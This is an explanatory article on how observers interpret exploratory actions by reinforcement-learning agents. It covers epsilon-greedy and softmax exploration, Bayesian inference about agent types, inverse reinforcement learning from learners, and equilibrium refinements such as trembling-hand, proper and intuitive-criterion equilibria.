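# When a learning agent's exploration is read by observers as a sign of its character

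## What is an exploratory action, and why would anyone read it as a sign of character?

An exploratory action is one that an agent chooses at random or to learn its effects, rather than because it currently looks best. Such actions are central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. When a program explores a maze alone, it loses only a little reward. But an observer, meaning any person or agent that sees the learner's actions and adjusts its own behavior in response, may read an exploratory action as a mistake, as hostility or as a lasting disposition, and treat the learner accordingly.

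Suppose two programs swap files every night. Each can send a good file or a junk one, and junk takes fewer resources to send. Both send good files for forty nights. One of them draws a random number each night, and if the number falls below a threshold its programmer set, it chooses between good and junk at random with equal odds. On the forty-first night the number falls below the threshold and the program sends junk, although nothing in its estimates favoured junk. Its partner now has to decide what to send the next night, and it can see the file but not the random process that led to it.

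Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a population of agents that learn by trial and error whether to cooperate with one another. Before each round an agent picks a partner, and all it can see of the candidates is the last action each of them took. The agents also act at random 5% of the time when they play, so an agent picking a partner cannot tell a candidate that has, in the paper's phrase, "recently explored defection" from one that defected for any other reason.

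### Why a learner has to explore

If a designer left out the random draw, the program would never send junk by accident, but it would also stop finding things out. The bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is the usual illustration of this loss. A learner repeatedly chooses among several "arms" and each time sees only the payout of the arm it chose.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph on the mathematics of such problems, works through a case with two arms. One arm always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 3/4 on average and is the better choice. A greedy learner tries each arm once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better arm pays nothing on its first trial. Its average then stands at 0 against 1/2, the greedy learner never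 pulls it again, and so the average never recovers. The learner gives up a quarter of a point per round for as long as it plays, or about 250 points in a thousand rounds. (One in four is the chance of a bad first pull only. A bad run later on springs the same trap, and if the learner settles ties in favour of the better arm, the total chance of getting stuck comes to one in three.)

Greed can do lasting harm because a bandit learner finds out about an action only by taking it. If every round revealed both payouts, the unlucky arm's average would correct itself while the learner was using the other one. The same lack of feedback makes exploration a social problem. Unless it has a simulator good enough to include the partner, the program in the file swap can discover what happens when it sends junk only by sending some to the partner.

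### How often, and by what rule

The simplest way to make a greedy learner explore is the epsilon-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε, the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value. Otherwise it picks uniformly at random from all actions, including that one. *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), which models learners in a cooperation game, gives 1% to 5% as the typical range for ε.

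Some exploration is invisible to an observer because the random pick can be the action the learner already preferred. With two actions, this happens in half of exploratory rounds on average, so the learner departs from its preferred action with probability ε/2. That is an average of one departure in forty rounds at ε = 5% and one in two hundred at 1%. Over a hundred rounds with fixed preferences, the 5% learner has a 92% chance of departing at least once and the 1% learner a 39% chance. A partner who waits long enough will see something odd from nearly any epsilon-greedy learner, however cooperative its estimates are.

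Epsilon-greedy is also indiscriminate. *Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, points out that the rule treats all actions other than the best alike, so a hopeless option gets as many random trials as a promising one. The common alternative is softmax, which ties the chance of an action to its estimated value Q:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature the learner picks among its actions almost evenly, and as τ falls towards zero it almost always picks the one it values most. With two actions and a temperature of 0.5, a learner that values them at 3 and 1 chooses the lower-valued one about 2% of the time. If it values them at 3 and 2.8, that rises to about 40%.

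How often an epsilon-greedy learner departs from its preferred action doesn't depend on how much lower it values the alternative. With a softmax learner, though, observers can take frequent departures as a sign that it currently values the two options almost equally. So "it was only exploring" excuses an epsilon-greedy learner's departures more fully than a softmax learner's.

A learning agent may never grow out of exploring. *Learning to Act* recommends that an agent behave more randomly early in its life and more greedily later, which makes sense in the bandit problem because the arms stay the same and the agent can eventually learn what each one yields. But an agent's partners are often learning too, so how well defection works against them this month may be a poor guide to next month. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that agents in such a setting need to keep exploring to keep up, and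 they hold the exploration rates in their simulation fixed. An observer of that kind of learner cannot just wait for the odd actions to stop.

### The game behind most of the research

Most work on this subject uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. The conventional payoffs are these, with the row player's points first:

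| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always scores higher in that round, earning 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5. Researchers vary the numbers (Anastassacos and colleagues use 4 in place of 5) but keep their order. The file swap has the same structure if sending a good file instead of junk lowers the sender's payoff, but by less than it raises the receiver's.

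The best-known strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the last one. A tit-for-tat player answers a defection with a defection, without considering whether the partner meant it. Most other observers try to infer the agent's type, which is game theory's term for the hidden trait, such as its goals, its payoffs or a fixed habit, that determines how it will act. An agent's reputation is what observers currently believe about its type, or a public score that stands in for that belief. "Character" is the everyday word for type, meaning a stable disposition that predicts future conduct.

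In a repeated game, observers have good reason to read actions as signs of character. Suppose the partner in the file swap has ten nights left and must settle on one course for all of them. If the program that sent junk is still a tit-for-tat player at heart, steady cooperation earns the partner 30 points and steady defection earns 14. If the program now always defects, cooperation earns nothing and defection earns 10. The best response to the junk file depends on which kind of program sent it, and a wrong guess loses the partner 16 points in the first case and 10 in the second. The partner therefore has reason to judge the program's character, though a single action is weak evidence for that judgment.

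The simulation by Anastassacos and colleagues shows how little an observer can learn from a single action. Its agents respond only to the other player's last action, so there are just four possible fixed rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and reverse tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of what the other player last did. An observer who sees one defection can't rule out any of the four. A constant defector would defect, as would a tit-for-tat player that had just met a defector or a reverse tit-for-tat player that had just met a cooperator. An unconditional cooperator would also defect one time in forty, by exploring.

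### Four ways to arrive at the same action

The observer has to make an attribution, a judgement of what caused the action. It helps to distinguish four causes, because each implies something different about the next round.

A slip is an action that the agent did not choose. For example, the agent picks "cooperate", but a dropped message or corrupted file causes a different action. Game theorists model slips as a small chance of error in carrying out a choice, which they call a tremble, and some of their definitions of equilibrium use this idea. Simulations often produce slips through execution noise, which flips a player's intended action at random before it takes effect. Slips happen as often as the machinery fails, and they carry no information about what the agent wants.

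In a random trial, as in epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent selects the action, but at random. To an observer, this looks very much like a slip, and it happens at the same steady, low rate. Unlike a slip, a random trial is something the learner has arranged, and the learner records the result.

In a deliberate experiment, the agent defects because it does not know what defection would bring and has judged that finding out is worth a round's payoff. Some algorithms experiment this way without any randomness. The upper confidence bound method, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* also covers, adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's average and takes the action with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the learner tries the action more often, so the method can choose a rarely tried action because of its margin alone. These experiments are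 frequent while the learner knows little and become rarer as it finds its answer. They are also the hardest case to judge morally, if that is the right word, because an agent testing whether its partner retaliates may be learning how the relationship works or checking what it can get away with.

The remaining explanation is settled intent, where the agent defected because, by its current estimates, defecting is the best action in that situation. It will defect again whenever the situation recurs, unless those estimates change. Retaliation also counts as settled intent. A tit-for-tat player that punishes a defector is following its rule, but an observer who missed the first defection will think the punishment was unprovoked.

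All four reach the partner as the same junk file. A careful observer can still weigh them by how common each one is and how likely it is to produce such a file, but many observers don't. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, describe a common baseline for models with public reputations, in which cooperation raises an agent's score and defection lowers it. This rule takes the action as its only input, so a random trial of defection and a calculated betrayal lower the score by the same amount. They object that earlier models treated exploration as mere learning noise, when under a reputation system it can "carry social meaning". They add that the meaning depends on who is exploring. An agent in good standing can lose trust through a stray defection, while one in bad standing may use a trial to win some back.

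Observers can also mistake exploration for a sign of good character. A habitual defector with ε = 5% cooperates at random about once in forty rounds, and a hopeful partner may take this cooperation for a peace offer.

### When a trial turns into a habit

A learner records the results of its trials in order to act differently afterwards, so its type can change while observers are trying to guess it. The discussion so far has treated the type as fixed, which is only approximately true for a learner.

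The agents in both simulations use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value and moves it part of the way towards each new result. Consider a simplified version that counts only the immediate payoff. Suppose the program values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2, and each result moves an estimate halfway. It defects at random while its partner cooperates, and collects 5, which raises the estimate for defecting from 2 to 3.5. The next round it defects again, this time because defecting has the higher estimate. If the partner has cooperated again, the estimate rises to 4.25, and a single random choice has produced a disposition to defect. Real learners usually move their estimates in smaller steps. With steps of a tenth, it would take four such trials for the estimate for defecting to pass 3. At one trial in forty rounds, the change would be slow,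 and a partner might well miss it.

Retaliation does not easily fix this. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat. It answers the program's first defection by defecting, so the program's second defection scores only 1 and its estimate for defecting drops to 2.25. On the third night the program goes back to cooperating, but the partner is now answering the second defection. The program scores 0 for its good file, and its estimate for cooperating drops from 3 to 1.5. Defection looks better again, because the punishment came a round late and lowered the estimate for the wrong action. Anastassacos and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of learning in such games. Part of an action's return comes from what other agents learn from it, and a learner can value the action properly only if those consequences appear in its recorded experience. Full Q-learning does better than the stripped-down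 version because its update also includes the estimated value of the situation that the action leads to. It can learn that defecting leads to a worse situation, provided that its description of the situation includes how the partner was last treated.

An observer who attributed the first junk file to chance would therefore have been right about the cause, but could still have been badly wrong about what the learner would do the following night. The best reason to take exploratory actions seriously as evidence of character is that even an innocent trial can teach the learner that it benefits from defecting. Whether it does benefit depends partly on the observer, whose reply is one of the results the learner records.

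## What can a careful observer infer from one odd action?

A careful observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much one action should shift its belief about an agent's type. The rule is easiest to apply using odds. The observer multiplies its prior odds on one type over another by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action under the first type divided by its probability under the second.

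### The same defection at different prices

Suppose the partner in the file swap has two types in mind. A cooperative explorer sends junk 5% of the time, as an epsilon-greedy learner that prefers good files would do with ε at 10%. A hostile program sends junk 95% of the time. The partner begins 90% confident that it faces the explorer, which is odds of 9 to 1. Then one junk file arrives:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}=\frac{9}{19}\approx 0.47$$

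Odds of 0.47 to 1 are a probability of about 0.32, so after one file the partner thinks the trusted program is probably an enemy. But if a good file comes the next night, the partner multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the probability returns to exactly 0.9.

If we replace the hostile program with an opportunist, which mostly behaves but sends junk 20% of the time, the junk file divides the odds by only 4, and belief in the explorer drops to 0.69. Belief recovers much more slowly, though, because an opportunist sends good files too. Each good file multiplies the odds by just 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the partner needs about eight of them to return to its earlier belief.

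| Junk rate of the type the partner suspects | Belief in the explorer after one junk file | Good files needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.32 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.47 | about 4 |
| 20% | 0.69 | about 8 |
| 10% | 0.82 | about 13 |

How much a trial damages trust depends on the alternative the observer has in mind. A partner that fears open hostility will be badly alarmed but quickly reassured. A partner that fears being quietly cheated will react less but stay suspicious for longer, because an opportunist also behaves well most nights. An explorer that sends junk one night in twenty still gains trust on average in every row of the table, but only slowly in the bottom row.

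With a belief of 0.32, the partner's best choice depends on whether it can change course later. In the previous section's case, it has ten nights left, faces either a tit-for-tat player or a constant defector, and must choose one course for all ten nights. Steady cooperation is better only if the partner puts the chance of tit-for-tat above 0.38, so at 0.32 it should defect throughout. If it can change course, it should send one more good file and base its next move on the reply. Ignoring further trials, steady cooperation is worth 9.6 points on average, steady defection 11.3, and sending one more good file before deciding 15.8. The partner loses one point by sending that file if the program is hostile. If it defected immediately instead, the reply would be less informative, because a tit-for-tat program would retaliate and look hostile too.

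### When the agent may have changed

The calculation so far leaves out the forty earlier good files. If an agent's type never changed, those files would be almost enough to identify it. Even when the alternative is an opportunist, forty good files raise the odds from 9 to 1 to about 8,700 to 1, and one junk file lowers them only to about 2,200 to 1.

But a long record protects a learner much less if its type can change. Suppose the partner thinks the explorer has a 1% chance of turning hostile for good on any night. Forty good files show only that it had not turned by last night. The junk file then lowers the partner's belief to about 0.83. If the partner puts the nightly chance of turning at 10%, its belief falls to about 0.31, the same as it would be without the forty good nights. Sensible observers can disagree about the same lapse by an agent with a spotless history, and I think the main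 reason is that they may differ on how easily such agents change, even when they agree on everything it has done.

### Treating intentions as hidden

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that reasons in this way throughout an iterated prisoner's dilemma. The disturbance in their game is execution noise on both players' actions, whose slips an observer cannot tell from random trials. (In their work ε is the noise rate, not an exploration rate.)

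The agent treats the two players' intentions in each round as a hidden state and their executed actions as noisy evidence of it, with a known noise rate. At 10% noise, the executed pair matches the intended pair 81% of the time. The agent learns by counting how the other player's intentions respond to the previous round. It uses active inference to choose actions, weighing their expected payoff plus the information they are expected to provide. Mahadew and Shock compared it with an otherwise identical agent that assumes every executed action was intended. That agent cannot represent the possibility that the other player meant to cooperate but slipped.

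Take a single observed defection first. Let p be the agent's prior probability that the other player intended to cooperate. A slip is the likelier explanation if

$$\varepsilon p > (1-\varepsilon)(1-p), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > 1-\varepsilon .$$

At 5% noise, the agent should forgive only if it was already more than 95% sure of the other player, so 90% was not enough in the file swap. For a given level of trust, more noise makes forgiveness easier to justify, but it also makes that trust harder to build.

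An agent that plans several rounds ahead can weigh a whole run of actions. Mahadew and Shock consider a window of h rounds and two hypotheses: the other player intends to cooperate throughout, with prior probability p^h, or intends to defect throughout. The largest number of defections that the agent should put down to noise is

$$k^*=\left\lfloor \frac{1}{2}\left(h+\frac{\ln\left(p^h/(1-p^h)\right)}{\ln\left((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\right)}\right)\right\rfloor .$$

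With even prior odds, the fraction is zero and the agent forgives defections in up to half the window. This limit rises with trust and falls with distrust, and it shifts more when noise is high because each action is then weaker evidence. With h = 5, ε = 0.10 and p = 0.907, the expression in the outer brackets is 5.2, so the agent forgives two defections in five.

The two hypotheses leave out anyone who cooperates in some rounds and defects in others, such as the opportunist. Mahadew and Shock also developed a version that includes these mixed runs. They report that this version tolerates the same number of defections wherever cooperation survives, and at most one fewer where cooperation has already collapsed.

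### Two careful observers facing each other

Mahadew and Shock ran each pairing 30 times with different random seeds, for 5,000 rounds a time. When two copies of the hidden-intention agent played each other, cooperation held up under light noise and then fell sharply:

| Noise rate | Learned p after mutual cooperation | p⁵ | Defections forgiven in five rounds | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
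| 5% | 0.954 | 0.79 | 2 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.61 | 2 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.26 | 2 | 25% |

The agents could still tell noise from hostility. Even at 15% noise, a player who means to cooperate throughout defects at most twice in 97% of five-round windows, compared with under 3% for a player who means to defect throughout. But p⁵, the chance that the other player's cooperative intent would last the whole window, fell. It closely tracks the cooperation rate, but p comes from the same runs, so the match describes the collapse in cooperation more than it predicts it. Mahadew and Shock add that three data points cannot establish the relationship.

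Mahadew and Shock's explanation of the collapse starts from the fact that noise never changes what either agent intends. When an unlucky run of flipped actions pushes one agent's belief in the other below one half, it decides to retaliate. This defection is deliberate, so the other agent correctly infers hostility and retaliates in turn. Both add these rounds to their counts, which lowers p and makes the next retaliation easier to trigger. Mahadew and Shock call the spiral "not a failure of inference but a consequence of its accuracy". The margin for cooperation is also small. At 10% noise, the one-step rule requires p above 0.90. After a round of mutual cooperation p is 0.907, but after any other kind of round it is at most 0.87.

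Against tit-for-tat, the hidden-intention agent does not collapse this way, because tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule and has no beliefs that retaliation could damage. Mahadew and Shock describe the agent's advantage over the face-value agent here as consistent, but it is small in their shorter tuning runs. At 10% noise, the hidden-intention agent reached mutual cooperation in 63% of rounds and the face-value agent in 57%, and both scored 2.57 points a round. In self-play, the face-value agent does worse under light noise, with 64% mutual cooperation against 82% at a 5% noise rate (again in the tuning runs). But its cooperation declines gradually as noise increases, and by 20% noise it is ahead, with 33% against 13%.

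A forgiving reading can also lower the observer's score. Once there was any noise, both agents learned to exploit win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats an action that scored well and switches otherwise. The hidden-intention agent scored slightly less because it trusted the other player at first and so began exploiting it later. Its advantage mostly disappeared in the stag hunt, a coordination game in which nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, so it matters less whether the other player meant to defect.

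The agents' starting assumptions made a large difference near the point of collapse. At 15% noise, agents that began by expecting reciprocity kept up mutual cooperation in 71% of rounds, against 26% for agents with no particular expectation and 14% for agents that expected defection. In the tuning runs at 5% noise, agents that revised their model of the other player every fifty rounds cooperated in 82% of rounds, against 16% for agents that revised it every five. Frequent revision gave each burst of noise more influence over the agents' trust.

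Mahadew and Shock acknowledge an important limit to the comparison, which is that they gave only the hidden-intention agent the true noise rate. They argue that the face-value agent could not have used the rate, because it has no hidden intention to apply it to, but they also report that a face-value agent with a noise-adjusted prior recovers much of the advantage. This limit matters for exploration because an observer seldom knows how often a learner explores, and the rate may change. If the partner in the file swap had assumed that an explorer sends junk once in a thousand nights instead of once in twenty, the junk file would have cut its belief from 0.9 to about 0.01.

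### Using the order of a learner's choices

An observer that knows it is watching a learner can learn from the agent's trials. Work on this belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behavior. Most research in that field assumes the agent is an expert, perhaps a slightly noisy one. The cooperative explorer in the file swap was a noisy expert in this sense, because it had fixed preferences and departed from them at random.

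An observer who assumes that a learning agent already knows its preferences can end up with a worse estimate of them than it started with. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) simulated learners choosing among four slot-machine arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying. An observer saw five choices but no payouts, and estimated each arm's chance of paying. When it used the correct model of the learner, its estimate improved for all five learning rules. When it took the learner for a noisy expert, it read early trials as preferences, and its estimate for three of the five rules ended up worse than before it had seen any choices.

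Win-stay, lose-shift is the clearest example of how the order of choices carries information. In a bandit problem where each arm either pays or doesn't, a player following this rule stays on an arm only if it paid, so an observer can infer the payout from the player's next choice but not from the first choice alone. Chan and colleagues prove that a helper who sees only this player's requests, and decides which arm to pull, can do as well as the best possible player who sees every payout. The rule itself is still a poor way to play, because the player keeps returning to bad arms.

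With more patient learners, the timing of choices can show how much worse one option is than another. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies this using a method called successive elimination. The learner tries all remaining options, or arms, in rotation and keeps a margin of error around each arm's average payout. It drops an arm for good once that arm's average trails the leader's by more than their two margins combined. The margins shrink on a fixed schedule, so an observer who knows the schedule can estimate the gap from when the learner drops the arm. An expert who pulled only the best arm would not reveal this gap. By the paper's formula, in a run of 10,000 rounds with payouts between 0 and 1, an arm dropped after 100 tries is about 0.86 worse than the best one, and an arm dropped after 1,000 tries is about 0.27 worse.

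Guo and colleagues also prove that the observer's error can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries the arm. More exploration therefore makes a learner easier to read, if the exploration responds to what the learner finds. They give a counterexample in which the learner picks at random for a set period and then commits to the arm with the best average. Its trials follow the same pattern whatever the payouts are, so they contain no information about how good the rejected arms were. Similarly, the observer can learn little from when an epsilon-greedy program produces random junk files, and has to look at whether the program's usual behavior changes afterwards.

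In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) infer a learner's goal from changes in its behavior. They assume that each new version of the behavior improves on the last, so the direction of change indicates the goal. They prove that if the learner updates by a softmax rule, two successive versions are enough to recover its reward function, up to differences that don't change the best behavior. In a small grid world, the learner's two versions scored −19.7 and 0.72, while an observer trained on the inferred rewards scored 5.68, the maximum.

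In that test, the observer had the learner's exact action probabilities. When it had only samples of the learner's behavior, it still beat the learner's last observed performance in three of four simulated robot tasks. In the fourth, a one-legged hopping robot often fell over early in training, and the observer did worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer mistook falling over for one of the learner's goals.

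These methods need a lot of information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) gives the observer the learner's internal policy settings after every update, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learning rate. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer with less. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best action approaches zero over time, it can work out which action the learner prefers, but not by how much. Their proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. The observer can't tell whether this learner values only that action or values all actions equally, however long it watches.

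An observer can infer more if the learner settles into softmax choice, where the frequencies of its actions reflect their values. But a single junk file does not reveal a frequency. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, make the same point about single actions, and in one experiment they estimated the learner's choice probabilities from batches of 500 to 2,000 choices. They also stress that the observer recovers the learner's current belief about its options, which may be wrong, and can do this reliably only while the learner is still exploring. Once the learner takes one action almost every time, the observer can't distinguish a large preference from a very large one.

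In most of this work the observer watches from outside, and the rewards come from a slot machine or a simulator. The partner in the file swap has a harder job, because its replies are part of the program's rewards. Suppose the partner answers the junk file with junk, and the program goes back to sending good files. The program may have made a random trial and returned to its usual behavior, or it may have tested whether it could send junk without retaliation and found that it couldn't. Because the partner retaliated, it can't tell these two explanations apart. If the partner had sent a good file instead, a program that was testing it would have had a reason to send junk again.

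## Is an unexpected move a mistake or a message?

The observers in the previous section could compare how often an explorer sends junk with how often a hostile program does. That comparison fails if every type the observer considers takes an action with probability zero. Game theorists often meet this case because they study Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Many of these equilibria have off-path actions, which nobody ever takes. A learner that explores will eventually take one, and the observer must then decide what it means.

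### Where Bayes' rule gives no answer

Fudenberg and He (2016), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, illustrate the problem with a small signaling game. In such a game a sender knows its own type and chooses an action, and a receiver sees the action but not the type before responding. Think of a program deciding whether to apply to a new file-swapping partner. It is a high type or a low type with equal probability. If it stays Out, both sides get 0. If it goes In, the receiver either accepts (Up) or refuses (Down), with these payoffs, the sender's first:

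| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| **High type goes In** | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| **Low type goes In** | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

If the receiver believes that an applicant is a high type with probability p, accepting earns it 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average. It should therefore accept when p is above 1/3.

In one equilibrium both types go In and the receiver accepts, since p is then 1/2. In another, both types stay Out because the receiver would refuse. Refusing makes sense only if the receiver would put p at 1/3 or less after seeing In, and Bayes' rule can't confirm or correct that belief:

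$$P(\text{high}\mid\text{In})=\frac{\tfrac12\times 0}{\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 0}$$

Zero divided by zero is undefined, so the receiver may believe anything. Oddly, the receiver here has to treat In as a sign of the low type, even though the high type earns exactly 1 more than the low type from going In, whatever the receiver does. As long as nobody goes In, the receiver sees no evidence against this belief.

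### Reading the move as a slip

One answer is to treat unexpected moves as mistakes, as if the player's hand had trembled. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, used this idea to repair his earlier definition of a "perfect" equilibrium, which had left difficulties in the parts of a game that play never reaches. He starts from a perturbed game, a copy of the original in which players must take every action with at least some small probability. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Equivalently, there must be some sequence of increasingly rare trembles against which each player's equilibrium strategy remains a best response.

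Suppose two programs can each open a shared folder or ignore it. Each gains 1 point if both open it and 0 otherwise. Both ignoring the folder is a Nash equilibrium, since neither program can gain by opening it alone. But if one program opens the folder by mistake with probability p, the other gains p on average by opening it and 0 by ignoring it. Opening is better however small p is, so the equilibrium in which both ignore the folder is not perfect.

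Selten's definition allows any pattern of trembles, which can bring bad equilibria back. Following an example of Myerson's, we can add a third option, a wipe command that hurts both programs. Each entry below is the payoff to both:

| | Open | Ignore | Wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **Ignore** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **Wipe** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

If the other program opens by mistake with probability p and wipes by mistake with probability q, opening earns p − 9q and ignoring earns −7q. Ignoring is at least as good whenever p is no more than 2q. Both programs ignoring the folder is now a perfect equilibrium, because the definition allows mistakes in which wiping is as likely as opening.

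Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, closed this gap by requiring more harmful mistakes to be much rarer. In a proper equilibrium, if one action has a lower payoff than another, its probability divided by the other's must go to zero as the trembles shrink. Against a program that nearly always ignores the folder, opening by mistake lowers the payoff by almost nothing and wiping lowers it by about 7. Wipes must therefore be far rarer than openings, so p exceeds 2q and the bad equilibrium is not proper. Myerson proved that proper equilibria always exist and are all perfect.

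*Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) criticises Myerson's thought experiment for giving no reason why severe mistakes should be rarer. For a learning program, that depends on the exploration rule: Myerson's assumption is a reasonable approximation for softmax exploration but a poor one for epsilon-greedy. Suppose the other program is an epsilon-greedy learner that currently prefers to ignore the folder. Its random picks open and wipe equally often, so p equals q and ignoring is the best reply. Suppose instead that it is a softmax learner with a temperature of 1 and accurate estimates of 0 for ignoring, 0 for opening and −7 for wiping. It opens the folder about half the time and wipes about once in 2,200 rounds, so opening is clearly the better reply.

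Kreps and Wilson applied trembles directly to beliefs in 1982. Their sequential equilibrium specifies a belief at every point where a player might have to act, including points that play never reaches. These beliefs must be limits of the ones that Bayes' rule gives when every action has positive probability. In the In/Out game, suppose the low type slips into In three times as often as the high type. However rare the slips are, the receiver should set p to 1/4 and refuse, so both types staying Out is a sequential equilibrium. If both types slip equally often, p stays at 1/2 and the receiver should accept. The receiver's response therefore depends on the ratio of the slip rates, which Kreps and Wilson's definition does not specify.

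Myerson's condition does fix the problem in this game. It applies to the sender's whole plan, made before the sender learns its type. When the receiver refuses applicants, a sender that plans to go In only as a high type loses 1 point on average, and one that plans to go In only as a low type loses 1.5. The condition requires the second plan to be much rarer, so the receiver should assume an applicant is a high type and accept it.

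### Reading the move as a message

The alternative is forward induction, in which an observer treats an unexpected action as deliberate and works out what kind of sender could have hoped to gain from it. Cho and Kreps gave a widely used version, the intuitive criterion, in 1987 and illustrated it with a game about choosing breakfast.

In the beer-quiche game, the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses beer or quiche for breakfast in front of a receiver, who then decides whether to start a fight. The receiver wants to fight only if the sender is weak. A strong sender prefers beer and a weak one prefers quiche. The sender gets 1 point for having its preferred breakfast and 2 points for avoiding a fight.

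There is an equilibrium in which both types eat quiche, because the receiver would fight anyone who drank beer. The strong type earns 2 and the weak type 3. Now suppose someone orders beer. The observer applies the intuitive criterion in two steps:

1. Rule out any type that could not gain from the action even if the receiver gave the most favourable sensible response. A weak beer drinker gets at most 2, less than the 3 it already has, so the observer rules it out. A strong one could get 3 instead of 2.
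2. Check whether a remaining type would gain once the receiver believes that only the remaining types are possible. A receiver who is sure that the beer drinker is strong will not fight. The strong type would therefore earn 3 by switching to beer, and the equilibrium fails.

The equilibrium in which both types drink beer survives. An unexpected order of quiche could benefit only the weak type, so the receiver fights anyone who orders it, and the weak type gets 1 from quiche instead of 2 from beer.

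The receiver would also choose not to fight after beer if it treated the order as a slip that both types make equally often, because its belief that the sender is strong would stay at 0.9. The two readings lead to different choices if fighting a weak beer drinker becomes much more rewarding. Fudenberg and He include a variant in which a receiver that still puts the chance of strength at 0.9 prefers to fight after beer. In the simplest version, this means raising the reward for fighting a weak beer drinker to more than nine times the reward for leaving a strong one alone. A receiver that treats beer as a uniform slip now fights, and the quiche equilibrium holds, but one that treats beer as a message is sure that the sender is strong and doesn't fight, so the equilibrium fails as before.

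The intuitive criterion can't settle the In/Out game, because both types would gain from going In if the receiver accepted. Stricter versions of forward induction compare how likely acceptance must be for each type to gain. The high type gains from going In if the chance of acceptance is above 1/2, and the low type only if it is above 3/4. Under Cho and Kreps's D1 criterion, the receiver therefore rules out the low type. Divine equilibrium, which Banks and Sobel proposed in the same year, is milder and only forbids the receiver from raising the probability of the low type above its starting value. Either criterion is enough to settle this game, since the receiver accepts when the two types are equally likely.

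Under forward induction, the strong type can send a message by ordering beer only if it knows what it would earn in equilibrium and expects the receiver to follow the argument. An exploring learner may do neither. It goes In because it does not know how the receiver will respond.

### Reading the move as an experiment

Fudenberg and He build their theory on this kind of sender. In their simplest model, a high type, a low type and a receiver play the In/Out game repeatedly. Each round, the receiver chooses one response for both senders and afterwards sees what each type did. A sender sees the response only if it went In, so it learns nothing by staying Out. Each player assumes the others follow fixed habits and does not try to influence them.

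In the numerical example, everyone starts out pessimistic. The senders put the chance of acceptance at about 48%, which makes going In worth about −0.1 to the high type and −1.1 to the low type. The receiver expects high types to go In a quarter of the time and low types three quarters of the time, so it puts p at 1/4 and plans to refuse.

What happens next depends on the senders' patience, measured by the discount factor, which is the value today of a point earned next round. With a discount factor of 0, senders care only about the current round, so both types stay Out forever and learn nothing. Fudenberg and He report that with a discount factor of 0.92 or more, the high type eventually goes In every round and the receiver accepts.

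At 0.92, this takes only two rounds. In the first, the high type applies, the low type does not, and the receiver refuses. The receiver has now seen a high type go In and a low type stay Out, which raises p from 1/4 to 2/5. The refusal lowers the high type's estimate of its chance of acceptance to about 32%, but the high type is patient enough to apply again, and the receiver accepts. The low type could now earn 1 point a round by applying too, but it never learns this.

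A high type with a discount factor of 0.5 would also apply in the first round but give up after the refusal. The receiver would then be ready to accept for the rest of the game, but neither sender would ever discover it.

### Why the high type keeps trying for longer

The sender faces a bandit problem in which going In is the uncertain arm. When the options are independent and the discount rate is constant, its best policy is always to choose the option with the highest Gittins index. An option's index is the highest average payoff per round that the sender can expect from it if free to stop using it at any time, with later rounds counting for less. The index includes the value of what the sender might learn from the option.

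Suppose a sender thinks it equally likely that the receiver always accepts or always refuses. The best plan is to go In once and continue only if the receiver accepts. With discount factor β, the indices are

$$I_{\text{high}}=\frac{2\beta}{2-\beta},\qquad I_{\text{low}}=\frac{3\beta-2}{2-\beta}.$$

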